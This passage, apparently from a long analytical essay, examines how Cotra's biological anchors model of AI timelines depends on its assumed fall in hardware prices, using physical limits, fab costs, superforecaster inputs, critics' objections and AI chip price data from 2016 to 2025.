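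At Cotra's ceiling, one operation can use at most 72 attojoules (an attojoule is 10⁻¹⁸ joules), compared with about 700,000 on an H100. To reach that ceiling, any replacement for today's chips has to keep the total energy for arithmetic, memory and communication within that limit.

Memory is the hardest part of reaching the ceiling. According to figures that Ho and colleagues collect, reading one bit from DRAM takes about 5 picojoules, enough for about 70,000 operations at the ceiling. Google's newest TPU performs about 39 operations for each bit it reads. For reading to use no more energy than arithmetic at the ceiling, it would have to become about 1,800 times as efficient, or chips would have to do about 1,800 times as much arithmetic with each bit, or some combination of the two.

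Optical links between and within chips could help with this. According to the 2026 edition of the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, a university survey of new technologies, they carry more data and use less energy than electrical links, but their materials are hard to combine with silicon. The model of Ho and colleagues gives a rough upper limit on what better links could achieve. If the chip's wires used no energy, switching alone would allow about 1.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per joule at 4 bits, just enough to reach the ceiling. At 16 bits, the chip would still fall short by a factor of 12. Only a computer that also did its arithmetic with light could avoid the energy of switching transistors, and the energy used by its lasers and by conversion to and from electrical signals would then have to fit within the 72 attojoules.

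Three-dimensional chips stack transistors, which shortens the wires but doesn't reduce the energy of each switch, and makes heat harder to remove. In the discussion under *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, a reader who works in the chip industry argues that cost is a more pressing problem than heat. Each layer needs its own passes through the factory's machines, so a ten-layer chip takes about ten times as much machine time as a single-layer chip. More passes also mean more defects. If each pass ruins 1% of chips, about 90% still work after ten passes and about 37% after a hundred.

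Stacking has worked best for storage, where every layer repeats the same simple pattern, but the number of passes still grows with the number of layers. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* reports that DRAM makers also plan to move to three-dimensional designs and expect much faster improvement from them. Because memory now makes up most of chip designers' spending on components, that would lower the price of training, but not by several factors of ten.

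Reversible computing addresses the energy problem most directly. An ordinary transistor turns nearly all its stored energy into heat each time it switches. A reversible circuit changes state slowly and recovers most of the energy for the next operation, so neither Landauer's limit nor the estimate by Ho and colleagues applies to it. A reversible circuit would have to recover about 98% of the energy that a conventional circuit loses to get from their 16-bit limit to Cotra's ceiling. At 4 bits, two-thirds would be enough. But a circuit that runs at a hundredth of the speed needs a hundred times as many chips to do the same work in the same time, so reversible computing would be economical only if chips became extremely cheap. Ho and colleagues say reversible circuits are very challenging to build with existing transistors.

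Quantum computing fits least well on Cotra's list. Quantum computers can solve certain problems in far fewer steps, but they do not make ordinary floating-point arithmetic cheaper. If they ever helped with training, they would reduce the number of FLOP required without changing the price per FLOP.

Timing is less of an obstacle, since Cotra's path stays below the limit for conventional chips until about 2060. The FinFET, the transistor design behind the recent fall in leakage, took about ten years to get from basic physics into mainstream products. A successor that worked in the laboratory by 2045 would probably be early enough. (Epoch AI, in its summary of the biological anchors report, lists optical computing among the possibilities the report ignores. For the price of computation, the report relies on such possibilities heavily.)

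### Factories that outgrow the economy

Chipmakers may run out of money well before they reach any physical limit. The cost of a leading chip factory has doubled about every four years, a pattern called Rock's law or Moore's second law. The same reader, commenting on *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, extrapolates it from a factory that TSMC opened in 2020 for $17 billion. World output was about $85 trillion that year and doubles roughly every 25 years. If both trends continued, by about 2080 a single factory would cost as much as the world produces in a year.

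The trend would have to break long before then, since one factory would cost 1% of world output by about 2047. The reader also mentions an estimate that factory costs grew by only 13% a year between 2001 and 2014, which moves the 1% mark to about 2061. If chipmakers could spend only a constant share of world output, their spending would double every 25 years instead of every four. The reader concludes that if a 3.5-year doubling time for FLOP per dollar had depended on ever more expensive factories, it would lengthen to something like 20 years.

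Another commenter replied that the output of a factory has grown along with its cost, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly steady. Chipmakers could then build fewer but larger factories without spending more in total. When larger factories became too expensive, they might accept smaller, somewhat less efficient ones.

The reader answered that nobody can build a fiftieth of a factory. A plant designed to cost a fiftieth as much would produce far less than a fiftieth of the output, because many of its machines cannot be scaled down. The newest lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, cost about €150 million each in 2021, compared with about €61 million for the previous type. They make their light by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser strong enough to turn them into plasma, and a laser too weak to do this would produce no light.

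I find the reply convincing for past progress, but I doubt it will hold in the future. A more expensive factory lowers the price of computation only if its transistor output grows faster than its cost. Each transistor became only 4% cheaper in the step from 5 to 3 nanometers, so output is now growing barely faster than cost. But Rock's law limits only the gains from shrinking transistors. Better memory, lower profit margins and more efficient chip designs could still improve price-performance, so a slowdown to a 20-year doubling time seems too pessimistic.

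### Research that gets harder

Chipmakers have sustained Moore's law by employing more and more researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. A constant doubling time is therefore a poor assumption for forecasts unless the number of researchers keeps growing.

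Tom Davidson built this into his 2023 model of AI takeoff, meaning the period in which AI goes from doing a modest part of human work to doing nearly all of it. *AI Timelines*, a published discussion between forecasters, groups his model with Cotra's as compute-based. Cotra makes the price of computation depend only on the year. In Davidson's model it depends on how much hardware research people and AI systems have done so far:

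**FLOP per dollar is proportional to (accumulated research)ʳ**

Each doubling of accumulated research produces r doublings of FLOP per dollar. The findings of Bloom and colleagues suggest that r is roughly five. Over about four decades, the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. This estimate assumes that FLOP per dollar responds to research in the same way as transistor counts, and that accumulated research grew as fast as the number of researchers.

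With r = 5, accumulated research must double every 12.5 years to keep the price-performance doubling time at 2.5 years, so research has to grow by 5.7% a year. Reaching Cotra's ceiling would take a 19-fold increase in accumulated research. If research grew only as fast as an economy expanding by 3% a year, the doubling time would eventually lengthen to 4.7 years, slightly longer than the superforecasters' 4.1 years.

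Chip companies pay for much of this research out of sales, so if spending on chips levelled off, research spending probably would too. Progress would then slow gradually. After research spending has grown 5.7% a year for a long time, accumulated research equals about 18 years of spending at the current level. If spending then stayed constant, accumulated research would take 18 years to double and another 36 to double again. The doubling time for FLOP per dollar would lengthen from 2.5 years at the start of the plateau to five years after 18 years and 7.5 after 36. If the plateau began in 2025, FLOP per dollar would improve about a thousandfold by 2078, compared with 2.5 million-fold if the doubling time stayed at 2.5 years.

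This matters for Cotra's forecast because she treats spending and hardware prices as separate trends. Her assumed budget for the largest training run reaches its cap of 1% of GDP in the early 2040s and then grows at only 3% a year. If total spending on AI chips followed the same path, research would slow at about the same time, and so would the fall in prices. Her model instead keeps the 2.5-year doubling time for another three decades. Phones and other products would still pay for some research on transistors, so the link between AI spending and hardware prices is probably weaker than the simple formula implies.

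AI could instead speed up progress by doing hardware research itself. If AI systems raised the amount of hardware research tenfold, then under the formula, accumulated research would double in 1.8 years and FLOP per dollar would rise 32-fold. Cheaper computation could then run more AI researchers, which would make computation cheaper still. Because r is greater than one, each round would be faster than the last until something stopped the loop.

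Ten times as many researchers do not produce ten times as much progress if they have to wait for the same laboratories and test chips. A new chip also takes years to get from design to large-scale production, and factories take years to build. These delays would slow progress less in circuit design, which AI systems can do mostly in software, than in new materials or manufacturing processes.

The loop can bring transformative AI closer only to the extent that weaker AI systems already speed up hardware research. A forecast that needs fully automated research to make the training run affordable assumes that the kind of AI it is supposed to predict already exists. Davidson avoids this circularity by having AI take over research tasks gradually. If the loop started, price-performance could reach its physical limit within years rather than decades, and whether that limit is 10²² or 10²⁴ FLOP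 per dollar would matter much more than the historical doubling time.

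## Turning the assumption into dates and testing how much it matters

A starting value, a doubling time and a ceiling give a price of computation for every year. A forecaster can test how much each one affects the date of transformative AI by changing it and keeping the rest of Cotra's model fixed. The table below varies the doubling time and keeps her starting value and ceiling. The 1.7-year doubling time comes from data on recent AI chips.

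| Doubling time (years) | Growth in FLOP per dollar, 2025–2040 | 2025–2050 | 2025–2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 450× | 27,000× | 2.5 million× (ceiling reached in 2061) |
| 2.5 | 64× | 1,000× | 260,000× |
| 3.5 | 20× | 140× | 7,400× |
| 4.1 | 13× | 69× | 2,000× |

If hardware price-performance improves at Cotra's rate rather than doubling every 4.1 years, as the superforecasters predicted, a dollar buys five times as much computation in 2040 and 130 times as much in 2070.

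### From prices to dates

Spending and algorithms also improve, so the date depends on the sum of three growth rates. Until one of them reaches a limit,

**years after 2025 = log₂(requirement ÷ FLOP affordable in 2025) ÷ (1/H + 1/S + 1/A)**

where H is the doubling time for FLOP per dollar, S the doubling time for spending and A the halving time for the training requirement.

Hadshar reports that Cotra's model sets S at 2.5 years, slightly longer than the two years Cotra argued for up to 2040. The dates below use 2.5 years until spending reaches 1% of US GDP, which is about $240 billion in 2025 and grows by 3% a year. They are also based on a requirement that halves every three years from 2025, a rate within Cotra's range. Better algorithms can reduce the requirement by at most 100-fold for the lifetime anchor, 1,000-fold for the middle neural network anchor and 10,000-fold for the highest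 one.

The lifetime anchor requires 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 25 times what $1 billion buys in 2025, a gap of 4.6 doublings. At Cotra's rate, the three trends together provide 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.33 = 1.13 doublings a year, so the training run becomes affordable after 4.1 years. If hardware price-performance instead doubles every 4.1 years, the run becomes affordable after 4.8 years.

| Hardware doubling time (years) | 10²⁸ FLOP (lifetime) | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP (middle neural network anchor) | 10³⁷ FLOP (highest neural network anchor) |
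|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 2029 | 2045 | 2053 |
| 2.5 | 2029 | 2049 | 2059 |
| 3.5 | 2030 | 2053 | 2066 |
| 4.1 | 2030 | 2054 | 2072 |

The dates produced by the slowest and fastest rates of hardware improvement differ by about a year for the lowest compute requirement and by 19 years for the highest. The gap widens partly because small differences in growth have longer to accumulate, and partly because spending and algorithmic progress reach limits. In 2025, hardware provides about a third of the growth in Cotra's model. Spending reaches its cap around 2047, and algorithms reach their limit later. From then on, hardware provides about nine-tenths of the growth, so the date depends almost entirely on how fast hardware improves.

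This calculation is simpler than Cotra's model, which uses smooth curves and a distribution of requirements. For the middle requirement it gives 2049, compared with a median of about 2052 in the full model. That is close enough for comparing inputs, though its later dates are probably somewhat too early.

Cotra's 2022 correction to the starting price moved her price path about eight years earlier, but it moves the dates in this calculation by only three to four years, because price is one of three things that improve. For the lifetime anchor, the correction still changes the date more than varying the doubling time across its whole range. Someone who expects a low compute requirement should therefore put more effort into estimating the current price than the trend.

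The same contrast came up in the comments on Hadshar's *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*. One commenter argued that the training requirement was by far the most important input, and that using a distribution he considered reasonable for it would bring Cotra's median forward to about 2030 with everything else unchanged. Hadshar replied that the other inputs might be negligible under the commenter's view, but not for someone who accepted Cotra's requirements.

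### What the superforecasters predicted

The doubling time of 4.1 years comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI or other threats to humanity. They worked in teams, exchanged arguments in writing and gave a median and four other percentiles for each forecast.

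The hardware question was about the lowest price, in 2021 dollars, of a billion FLOP/s on "a widely-used processor" at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Two others were about spending on computation for the largest AI experiment and how much more efficiently researchers would be able to train an image classifier. For each question, 31 or 32 superforecasters gave forecasts. Hadshar converted their answers into inputs for Cotra's model, inferring the price halving time from the forecasts for 2024 and 2050.

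| Input | Cotra (2020) | Superforecasters' median | Superforecasters' range |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar at the start | 4 × 10¹⁷ (2025) | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Price halving time (years) | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.6 to 7.5 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) | $10 million to $70 million |
| Spending doubling time (years) | 2.5 | 8.4 | 6.7 to 11.2 |
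| Requirement halving time (years) | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 to 3.4 |

The tournament had no question about the training requirement or the ceiling, so Hadshar kept Cotra's values for both. The model then gave these probabilities that someone could afford to train transformative AI:

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | 8% | 46% | 78% | about 2050 |
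| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

Hadshar treats the last two rows as a 90% confidence interval. Their inputs are group medians of each person's 5th and 95th percentiles, so they show how uncertain a typical superforecaster was. But the aggressive row combines the favorable extremes for prices, spending and algorithms. If the three were independent, the chance of all of them turning out that favorably would be about 1 in 8,000. They are probably related to some extent, but the range between the two rows still covers much more than 90% of what the superforecasters thought likely.

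The experts' hardware and spending forecasts were closer to Cotra's, though their median inputs gave similar results. Their most aggressive inputs gave a 51% chance of transformative AI by 2050, the only case in the tournament that exceeded Cotra's result. Only five or six of the experts who answered these questions specialized in AI, too few to analyze separately.

In a survey at the end of the tournament, the superforecasters' own median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, whereas Cotra's model gave about 35% with their inputs. Part of the gap may come from the survey's definition of transformative AI, which required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a single year. The superforecasters gave a 13% probability to artificial general intelligence by 2070, which the survey defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labor or an equally profound transformation.

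### How much of the 40-year delay is due to hardware?

Changes to all three trends together moved the median from about 2050 to about 2090, and Hadshar identifies spending as the largest single cause. The simplified calculation can separate the trends' effects. Here it uses the middle requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP and replaces Cotra's inputs with the superforecasters' medians, using their 2024 values for 2025.

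| Inputs taken from the superforecasters | Year affordable |
|---|---|
| None | 2049 |
| Hardware | 2053 |
| Algorithms | 2045 |
| Spending | 2066 |
| Hardware and spending | 2081 |
| All three | 2081 |

Switching to the superforecasters' hardware inputs delays affordability by less than five years with Cotra's spending, but by 15 years with the superforecasters' spending. Hardware therefore accounts for between a seventh and a half of the total delay in this calculation, depending on which input changes first. The hardware rate matters more when spending grows slowly because hardware must then provide most of the remaining growth. Faster algorithmic progress makes no difference in the last row because algorithms reach their limit well before 2081 either way.

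The tournament is therefore weak evidence that a slower fall in prices alone would delay transformative AI by decades. Its spending forecasts failed first. According to Hadshar, by 2023 developers had already spent more on a training run than the superforecasters' median forecast for the end of 2024. The price forecast was also wrong, because actual FLOP per dollar was above its entire 90% range.

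In *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, Hadshar chooses her own inputs. Because the early forecasts had been so far off, she put little weight on the superforecasters' median halving time and used their most aggressive value, 2.6 years. She also assumed a higher starting FLOP per dollar and somewhat faster algorithmic progress than Cotra had, and a starting training run of $650 million. These inputs gave about a 53% probability of transformative AI by 2050, slightly above Cotra's 46%. She did not adopt this as her own forecast because she had not examined the training requirement.

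### More cautious hardware assumptions

According to Cold Takes, the conservative version of Cotra's forecast assumes that price-performance doubles every 3.5 years and can rise at most four orders of magnitude above its level at the time. Starting from the 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar implied for 2020, the ceiling is 10²¹ FLOP per dollar. Other inputs are also more cautious, but the weighted probability of transformative AI by 2100 is still about 50%. Only the evolution anchor gives a lower probability.

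If only the two hardware values change, the simplified calculation gives 2030 for the low requirement, 2053 for the middle one and 2073 for the high one. The lower ceiling affects only the last date. With the 3.5-year doubling time alone, the high requirement would become affordable in 2066. But the ceiling stops price-performance from improving after about 2065, and algorithms have reached their limit by then too, so developers have to wait for economic growth to enlarge the budget.

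In 2022, Scott Alexander tried a different combination of assumptions in *Biological Anchors*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He lengthened the halving time for prices to 3.5 years, cut the spending cap to 0.1% of GDP, lowered economic growth to 2% and changed the weights on the anchors. He also made algorithms improve faster, with a halving every 1.5 years. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Alexander concluded that the changes "don't really do much", but some of them moved the date in opposite directions, so his result cannot show how much the hardware rate matters alone.

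All these calculations treat the trends in hardware, software and spending as independent. If slow hardware progress led developers to put more effort into software, as Karnofsky expected in Cold Takes, the dates would depend less on the hardware rate. If a plateau in AI spending also slowed chip research, the dates would move further than they do in these tables.

### A single value for an uncertain rate

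In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the study of 470 GPUs, shared Barnett's objection to single values. He called the model overconfident because it used "static singular values" for the halving times of prices and algorithms, and thought these should be distributions that change over time.

Both were right about the method. How much it matters for hardware can be estimated from the superforecasters' range. By 2050, their most aggressive hardware inputs give about 390 times as many FLOP per dollar as their most conservative ones, a difference of 2.6 orders of magnitude. Cotra's distribution of training requirements covers more than 20. If the two are independent, their widths combine as

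**√(20² + 2.6²) ≈ 20.2**

so including the uncertainty about hardware widens the total by about 1%. Barnett expected the range of dates to become much wider, but hardware alone would not do that. It would take large uncertainty in the other trends, or several trends erring in the same direction.

The omission is more serious for someone who is less uncertain about the compute requirement. With the requirement fixed at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP and the rest of Cotra's inputs unchanged, the superforecasters' range for hardware gives dates from 2047 to 2073. Cotra's date, 2049, is close to the early end. The range mostly adds late dates because its fastest halving time, 2.6 years, is slightly slower than Cotra's. In general, though, more uncertainty should raise the probability of AI before 2030 as well as the probability of long delays, as a commenter on *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*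 pointed out.

Hobbhahn's forecasts also show that other inputs can easily outweigh the hardware assumption. He assumed slower hardware progress than Cotra, with a doubling time of 2.8 years in his best guess and three years in his personal forecast. His medians were nevertheless about 2036 and 2041, respectively, because he assumed faster algorithmic progress and a smaller training requirement. In December 2023 he withdrew his pessimism about hardware, which he had based on 32-bit speeds, and wrote that his median was now 2030 or earlier.

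Algorithmic progress turned out to be the trend that most needed a range. In the 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compares Cotra's assumptions with estimates based on data from 2020 to 2025. Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the estimate was 3 times. Over ten years, that difference amounts to 3.6 orders of magnitude, more than the superforecasters' whole range for hardware by 2050. Shortening the hardware doubling time from 2.5 years to 1.7 has a smaller effect, raising the yearly growth factor from 1.32 to 1.50.

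Alexander thinks a formal sensitivity analysis with distributions for these trends might have revealed how important algorithms were. That would have required a distribution for algorithmic progress wide enough to include the true rate. Cotra had adjusted the published estimates toward slower progress, so a narrow range around her best guess would have missed it.

### Is the model just Moore's law?

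The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model was mostly an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, any finite amount eventually becomes affordable, even the amount needed to rerun evolution. The biological estimates would then contribute little to the conclusion that transformative AI is likely this century.

Dan Luu, a software engineer, restates the objection in *Futurist predictions*, a review of how well past predictions about technology turned out. He notes that the model's probability for 2100 ranges from 34% to 88% depending only on how much FLOP per dollar improves. In his view, Cotra's value for this improvement was "picked out of thin air" by someone without deep knowledge of semiconductors. He asks why anyone should expect six more orders of magnitude, or consider four a conservative figure. Reruns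 of the spreadsheet with different total improvements give:

| Total improvement in FLOP per dollar | Probability by 2100 |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| 864× | 52% |
| 86,400× | 66% |
| 8.6 million× (roughly Cotra's assumption) | 78% |
| Unlimited free computation | 88% |

These numbers support part of the criticism. More than half of Cotra's 78% depends on better hardware, and the model leaves out the uncertainty about how much hardware will improve. But the probability rises gradually, by about six percentage points for each tenfold improvement, so the result doesn't depend on a single threshold. An 86,400-fold improvement on 2020 price-performance would reach about 10²² FLOP per dollar, roughly the limit for conventional chips. Accepting that limit would lower the probability for 2100 from 78% to 66%.

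The probability in the first row is still 34%, even though computers never improve, because spending and algorithms can still grow. By 2100, 1% of US GDP would be about $2.2 trillion, which would buy 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP at Cotra's 2025 price. With algorithms 100 times as efficient, that would be equivalent to 9 × 10³¹ FLOP, close to the median for the lowest neural network anchor. The result therefore doesn't depend on Moore's law alone, though Luu could fairly reply that a century of growth in spending and algorithms is also an assumption.

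Alexander gives two replies in his Astral Codex Ten retrospective. The first is that every forecast has background assumptions, such as no meteor hitting the Earth, and that a model can still be useful for calculating what follows from them. The comparison goes too far, because a reasonable person can doubt that computation will keep getting cheaper at the same rate for 50 years, while hardly anyone disputes the assumption about meteors.

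His second reply is better. He says AI now seems likely to reach human level before Moore's law breaks down, in which case later hardware progress would matter little. Davidson's related model gives a date of 2030 when its inputs are replaced with recent estimates. Cotra's hardware assumption implies only a fourfold improvement in price-performance from 2025 to 2030. This is a good answer for forecasts of the next ten years, but it does not justify the probabilities for the second half of the century, where nostalgebraist's criticism was strongest.

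### Would even extreme requirements become affordable?

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepted many criticisms of the report's model but thought it could still show which dates would be surprising. He wrote that by 2060 developers could afford some of the largest training runs anyone might imagine needing, and that by 2100 they could afford as much computation as all the animals in history had performed. Partly for this reason, he put the probability of transformative AI at about 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100.

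The claim for 2060 corresponds roughly to the highest neural network anchor, at 10³⁷ FLOP. With Cotra's inputs, the simplified calculation gives 2059, so the claim barely holds. A doubling time of 3.5 years puts the date six years after 2060, and 4.1 years puts it 12 years after. At every hardware rate in the table, this requirement still becomes affordable well before 2100. But in Alexander's 2022 rerun, where spending was also much lower, the same anchor had only a 40% chance of becoming affordable this century.

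Rerunning evolution takes about 10⁴¹ FLOP. With a budget of $2.2 trillion and Cotra's ceiling, a developer in 2100 could buy 2.2 × 10³⁶. The remaining gap is a factor of 45,000, which better algorithms have to close. The model allows them up to a 100,000-fold improvement for this anchor, so the requirement is just within reach:

| Hardware assumption | Affordable in 2100, counting better algorithms | Compared with 10⁴¹ FLOP |
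|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years, ceiling 10²⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁴¹ | about twice as much |
| 3.5 years, ceiling 10²⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁴¹ | about twice as much |
| 4.1 years, ceiling 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10⁴⁰ | 3.5 times too little |
| 2.5 years, ceiling 10²² | 2.2 × 10³⁹ | 45 times too little |
| 3.5 years, ceiling 10²¹ | 2.2 × 10³⁸ | 450 times too little |

The first two rows are equal because both trends reach the ceiling by 2100. The last row uses the hardware values from Cotra's conservative version. Its result is consistent with Barnett's observation in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* that her conservative assumptions do not come very close to making a rerun of evolution affordable by the end of the century.

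Karnofsky's statement about evolution is therefore true only if there is a new computing technology or far better algorithms than Cotra allowed for. His probabilities depend much less on either, because Cotra gave the evolution anchor only 10% weight. Even the superforecasters' median inputs give a 60% probability by 2100, well within the range of about one in three to 90% that he considered reasonable. Their most conservative inputs give 31%, just below that range.

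## Comparing the assumed rate with AI chips sold since 2020

Cotra's doubling time of 2.5 years means that computation per dollar grows by 32% a year, or fourfold between 2020 and 2025. Several groups have used the purchase prices of AI chips to measure the growth in computation per dollar over all or part of that period. Their main results are doubling times of 1.7 to 2.6 years. Much of the disagreement arises because the comparisons start with different chips and treat number formats differently.

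### Weighting chips by what buyers spent

The measurement with the widest range of chip makers comes from Epoch AI, which in 2026 combined its estimates of chip sales with prices for 24 accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, a Chinese designer. For each quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025, it calculated

**performance per dollar = total performance of all chips sold ÷ total spending on them**

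A chip counts in proportion to the money spent on it, so a bargain that hardly anyone can get has little effect.

Performance here is peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An A100 at 16 bits scores 312 trillion × 16, or about 5 × 10¹⁵ bit-operations per second. A chip that runs exactly twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16 has the same score in both formats, so halving the bits does not by itself raise the score. If each chip uses its fastest format, Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, performs about 800 times as many operations per second as the P100 from 2016, but its score is only about 200 times as high.

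On this measure, performance per dollar rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ in the first quarter of 2023 to 1.4 × 10¹² in the last quarter of 2025, in constant 2025 dollars. The fitted trend is growth of 49% a year (90% interval: 36% to 66%), which is a doubling time of 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3). Cotra's doubling time of 2.5 years is just outside that interval. Without the inflation adjustment, growth is 45% a year.

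Comparing only the first and last quarters suggests slower progress, with performance per dollar rising 2.5-fold in two and three-quarter years, or doubling every 2.1 years. The fitted line is steeper because the first quarter was almost 30% above it. Chips in Epoch AI's "other" category, which includes most of Google's TPUs, made up nearly a third of spending in that quarter and offered 60% more performance per dollar than an H100. By the end of 2023, growth in H100 sales had reduced the category's share to an eighth, so the average fell slightly that year even though no major chip had become worse value.

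The table shows averages of Epoch AI's quarterly figures for each chip, scaled so that an H100 at its 2025 price equals 1.

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Blackwell share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, first | 0.92 | 0% |
| 2023, last | 0.89 | 0% |
| 2024, second | 0.98 | 0% |
| 2024, last | 1.29 | 20% |
| 2025, second | 1.96 | 60% |
| 2025, last | 2.32 | 79% |

Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nearly all the improvement in the series comes from this single change of generation. The 90% interval therefore looks too narrow, because twelve quarters that cover one such change contain much less information about the long-run rate than twelve independent observations would.

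Export controls explain some of the flat period. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US rules, and the chip offers about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. It accounted for roughly a tenth of all spending in 2024. Without the H20, performance per dollar would have grown about twice as fast up to mid-2024, though still slowly. The trend for the whole period would hardly change, since sales of the H20 had ended by the last quarter of 2025.

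Epoch AI uses a single price for most chips, so the series misses later discounts. The exception is the H100, whose price falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. If other chips also became cheaper while on sale, true growth could differ somewhat from the estimate. The prices cover only the chip or its module, not the rest of the server.

Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 offered the best value, with 2.5 times and almost twice the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, respectively. Epoch AI prices the Google and Amazon chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include its profit margin. The two chips together accounted for only 5% of spending in the last quarter of 2025. The series understates performance per dollar for a forecast about Google's own training runs, but that does not show that Google's costs have fallen faster than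 Nvidia's prices.

### Comparing one generation with the next

Individual chips can be compared over a longer period than the sales data covers. In Epoch AI's table, the A100 scores 0.63 in early 2023 and the GB300 scores 2.33 at the end of 2025, a 3.7-fold gain. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, so the gain took about five years, which implies a doubling time of 2.6 years. But the table adjusts the A100's price for inflation only from 2023. Including earlier inflation raises the gain to about 4.3-fold and shortens the doubling time to 2.4 years.

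Epoch AI finds a much faster rate when measuring from the P100, the predecessor of the V100. The GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 in real terms but is 37 times as cost-effective. That gain took nine years, which is a doubling time of 1.7 years.

The difference between 1.7 and 2.4 years is mostly due to the V100, which came out only a year after the P100 and introduced Tensor Cores. At the price of about $10,000 mentioned earlier, it offered

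1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 16 ÷ $10,000 = 2 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar.

The GB300 offers about seven times as much before adjusting for inflation and about nine times as much after. The inflation-adjusted gain over eight years is equivalent to doubling every 2.5 years, which matches Cotra's figure. A comparison that starts with the P100 includes the one-time gain from Tensor Cores, while Cotra's forecast started from a chip that already had them.

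| Starting chip | Years to the GB300 | Gain in performance per dollar | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 9 | 37× | 1.7 |
| V100 (2017) | 8 | about 9× | 2.5 |
| A100 (2020) | 5 | 4.3× | 2.4 |
| H100 (2022) | 3 | 2.9× | 1.9 |

The last two rows help explain why the sales data show such fast growth. The H100 was more than three times as fast as the A100 at 16 bits but cost about 2.5 times as much, so performance per dollar rose only 1.3-fold, or 1.5-fold after adjusting for inflation. Jacob, the LessWrong user who regretted not taking a bet against falling prices, was almost right about the H100. Blackwell then improved performance per dollar much more. Epoch AI's series starts when the H100 was already the best-selling chip, so it includes the large gain from Blackwell but leaves out most of the smaller gain from the A100 to the H100.

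The method has the same weakness as Cotra's comparison of the V100 with the A100, since its result depends on two prices. Epoch AI's figures imply a price of about $12,000 for an A100 and $42,000 for a GB300, which gives a doubling time of 2.4 years. The doubling time would be 2.7 years if early buyers paid $10,000 for an A100, and 2.1 years if they paid $15,000.

### How much came from narrower number formats

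Weighting speed by bits removes the gain from a narrower format only if halving the bits doubles the speed. On Nvidia's GB300, going from 8 bits to 4 triples it. Nvidia's specifications for dense arithmetic, which exclude the doubled speeds for sparse data, are 2.5 quadrillion operations per second at 16 bits, 5 quadrillion at 8 and 15 quadrillion at 4. Multiplying each speed by the number of bits gives a score of 40 quadrillion at 16 and 8 bits and 60 quadrillion at 4. Epoch AI's figures match the higher score, so they are 1.5 times what they would be at a fixed 16 bits.

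Performance per dollar in 16-bit operations alone rose only 2.8-fold after inflation from the A100 to the GB300, doubling every 3.3 years. The doubling time is 3.0 years starting from the V100 and 3.1 years starting from the H100. These three doubling times are much closer together than those in the table above, which suggests that changes in number formats caused some of the apparent variation between generations.

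The GB300 provides fewer 8-bit and 16-bit operations per dollar than its immediate predecessor, the GB200, which came out in late 2024. The two are equally fast at those precisions, but the GB200 costs roughly an eighth less. The GB300 does have more memory and much faster 4-bit arithmetic. Scoring it at 8 or 16 bits in the sales data lowers fitted growth for 2023 to 2025 from 49% to 40% a year, which gives a doubling time of about two years. Using only the first and last quarters gives 2.6 years.

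Cotra's formula counts operations, regardless of how many bits each one uses, so neither the bit-weighted score nor a fixed format quite matches what she forecast. The next table compares the A100 at 16 bits with the GB300 in each format, after adjusting for inflation.

| Format on the GB300 | Gain in operations per dollar since the A100 | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2.8× | 3.3 |
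| 8 bits | 5.7× | 2.0 |
| 4 bits | 17× | 1.2 |

The 8-bit row is the fairest test of Cotra's assumption, because her starting value used 16-bit arithmetic, her list of expected improvements included a move to 8 bits, and developers have since trained large models with 8-bit arithmetic. In that row, hardware improved slightly faster than she assumed, with a measured gain of 5.7-fold over those five years, compared with the fourfold gain her rate implies.

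The 4-bit row may become the relevant one if the largest developers adopt 4-bit training, but most of its 17-fold improvement comes from the number format. Going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of six, and everything else for a factor of 2.8. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, a topic overview last updated in November 2026, confirms that little room remains for further gains from lower precision. Without such gains, the record since 2017 supports a doubling time closer to three years.

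### Nvidia's data-center GPUs since 2007

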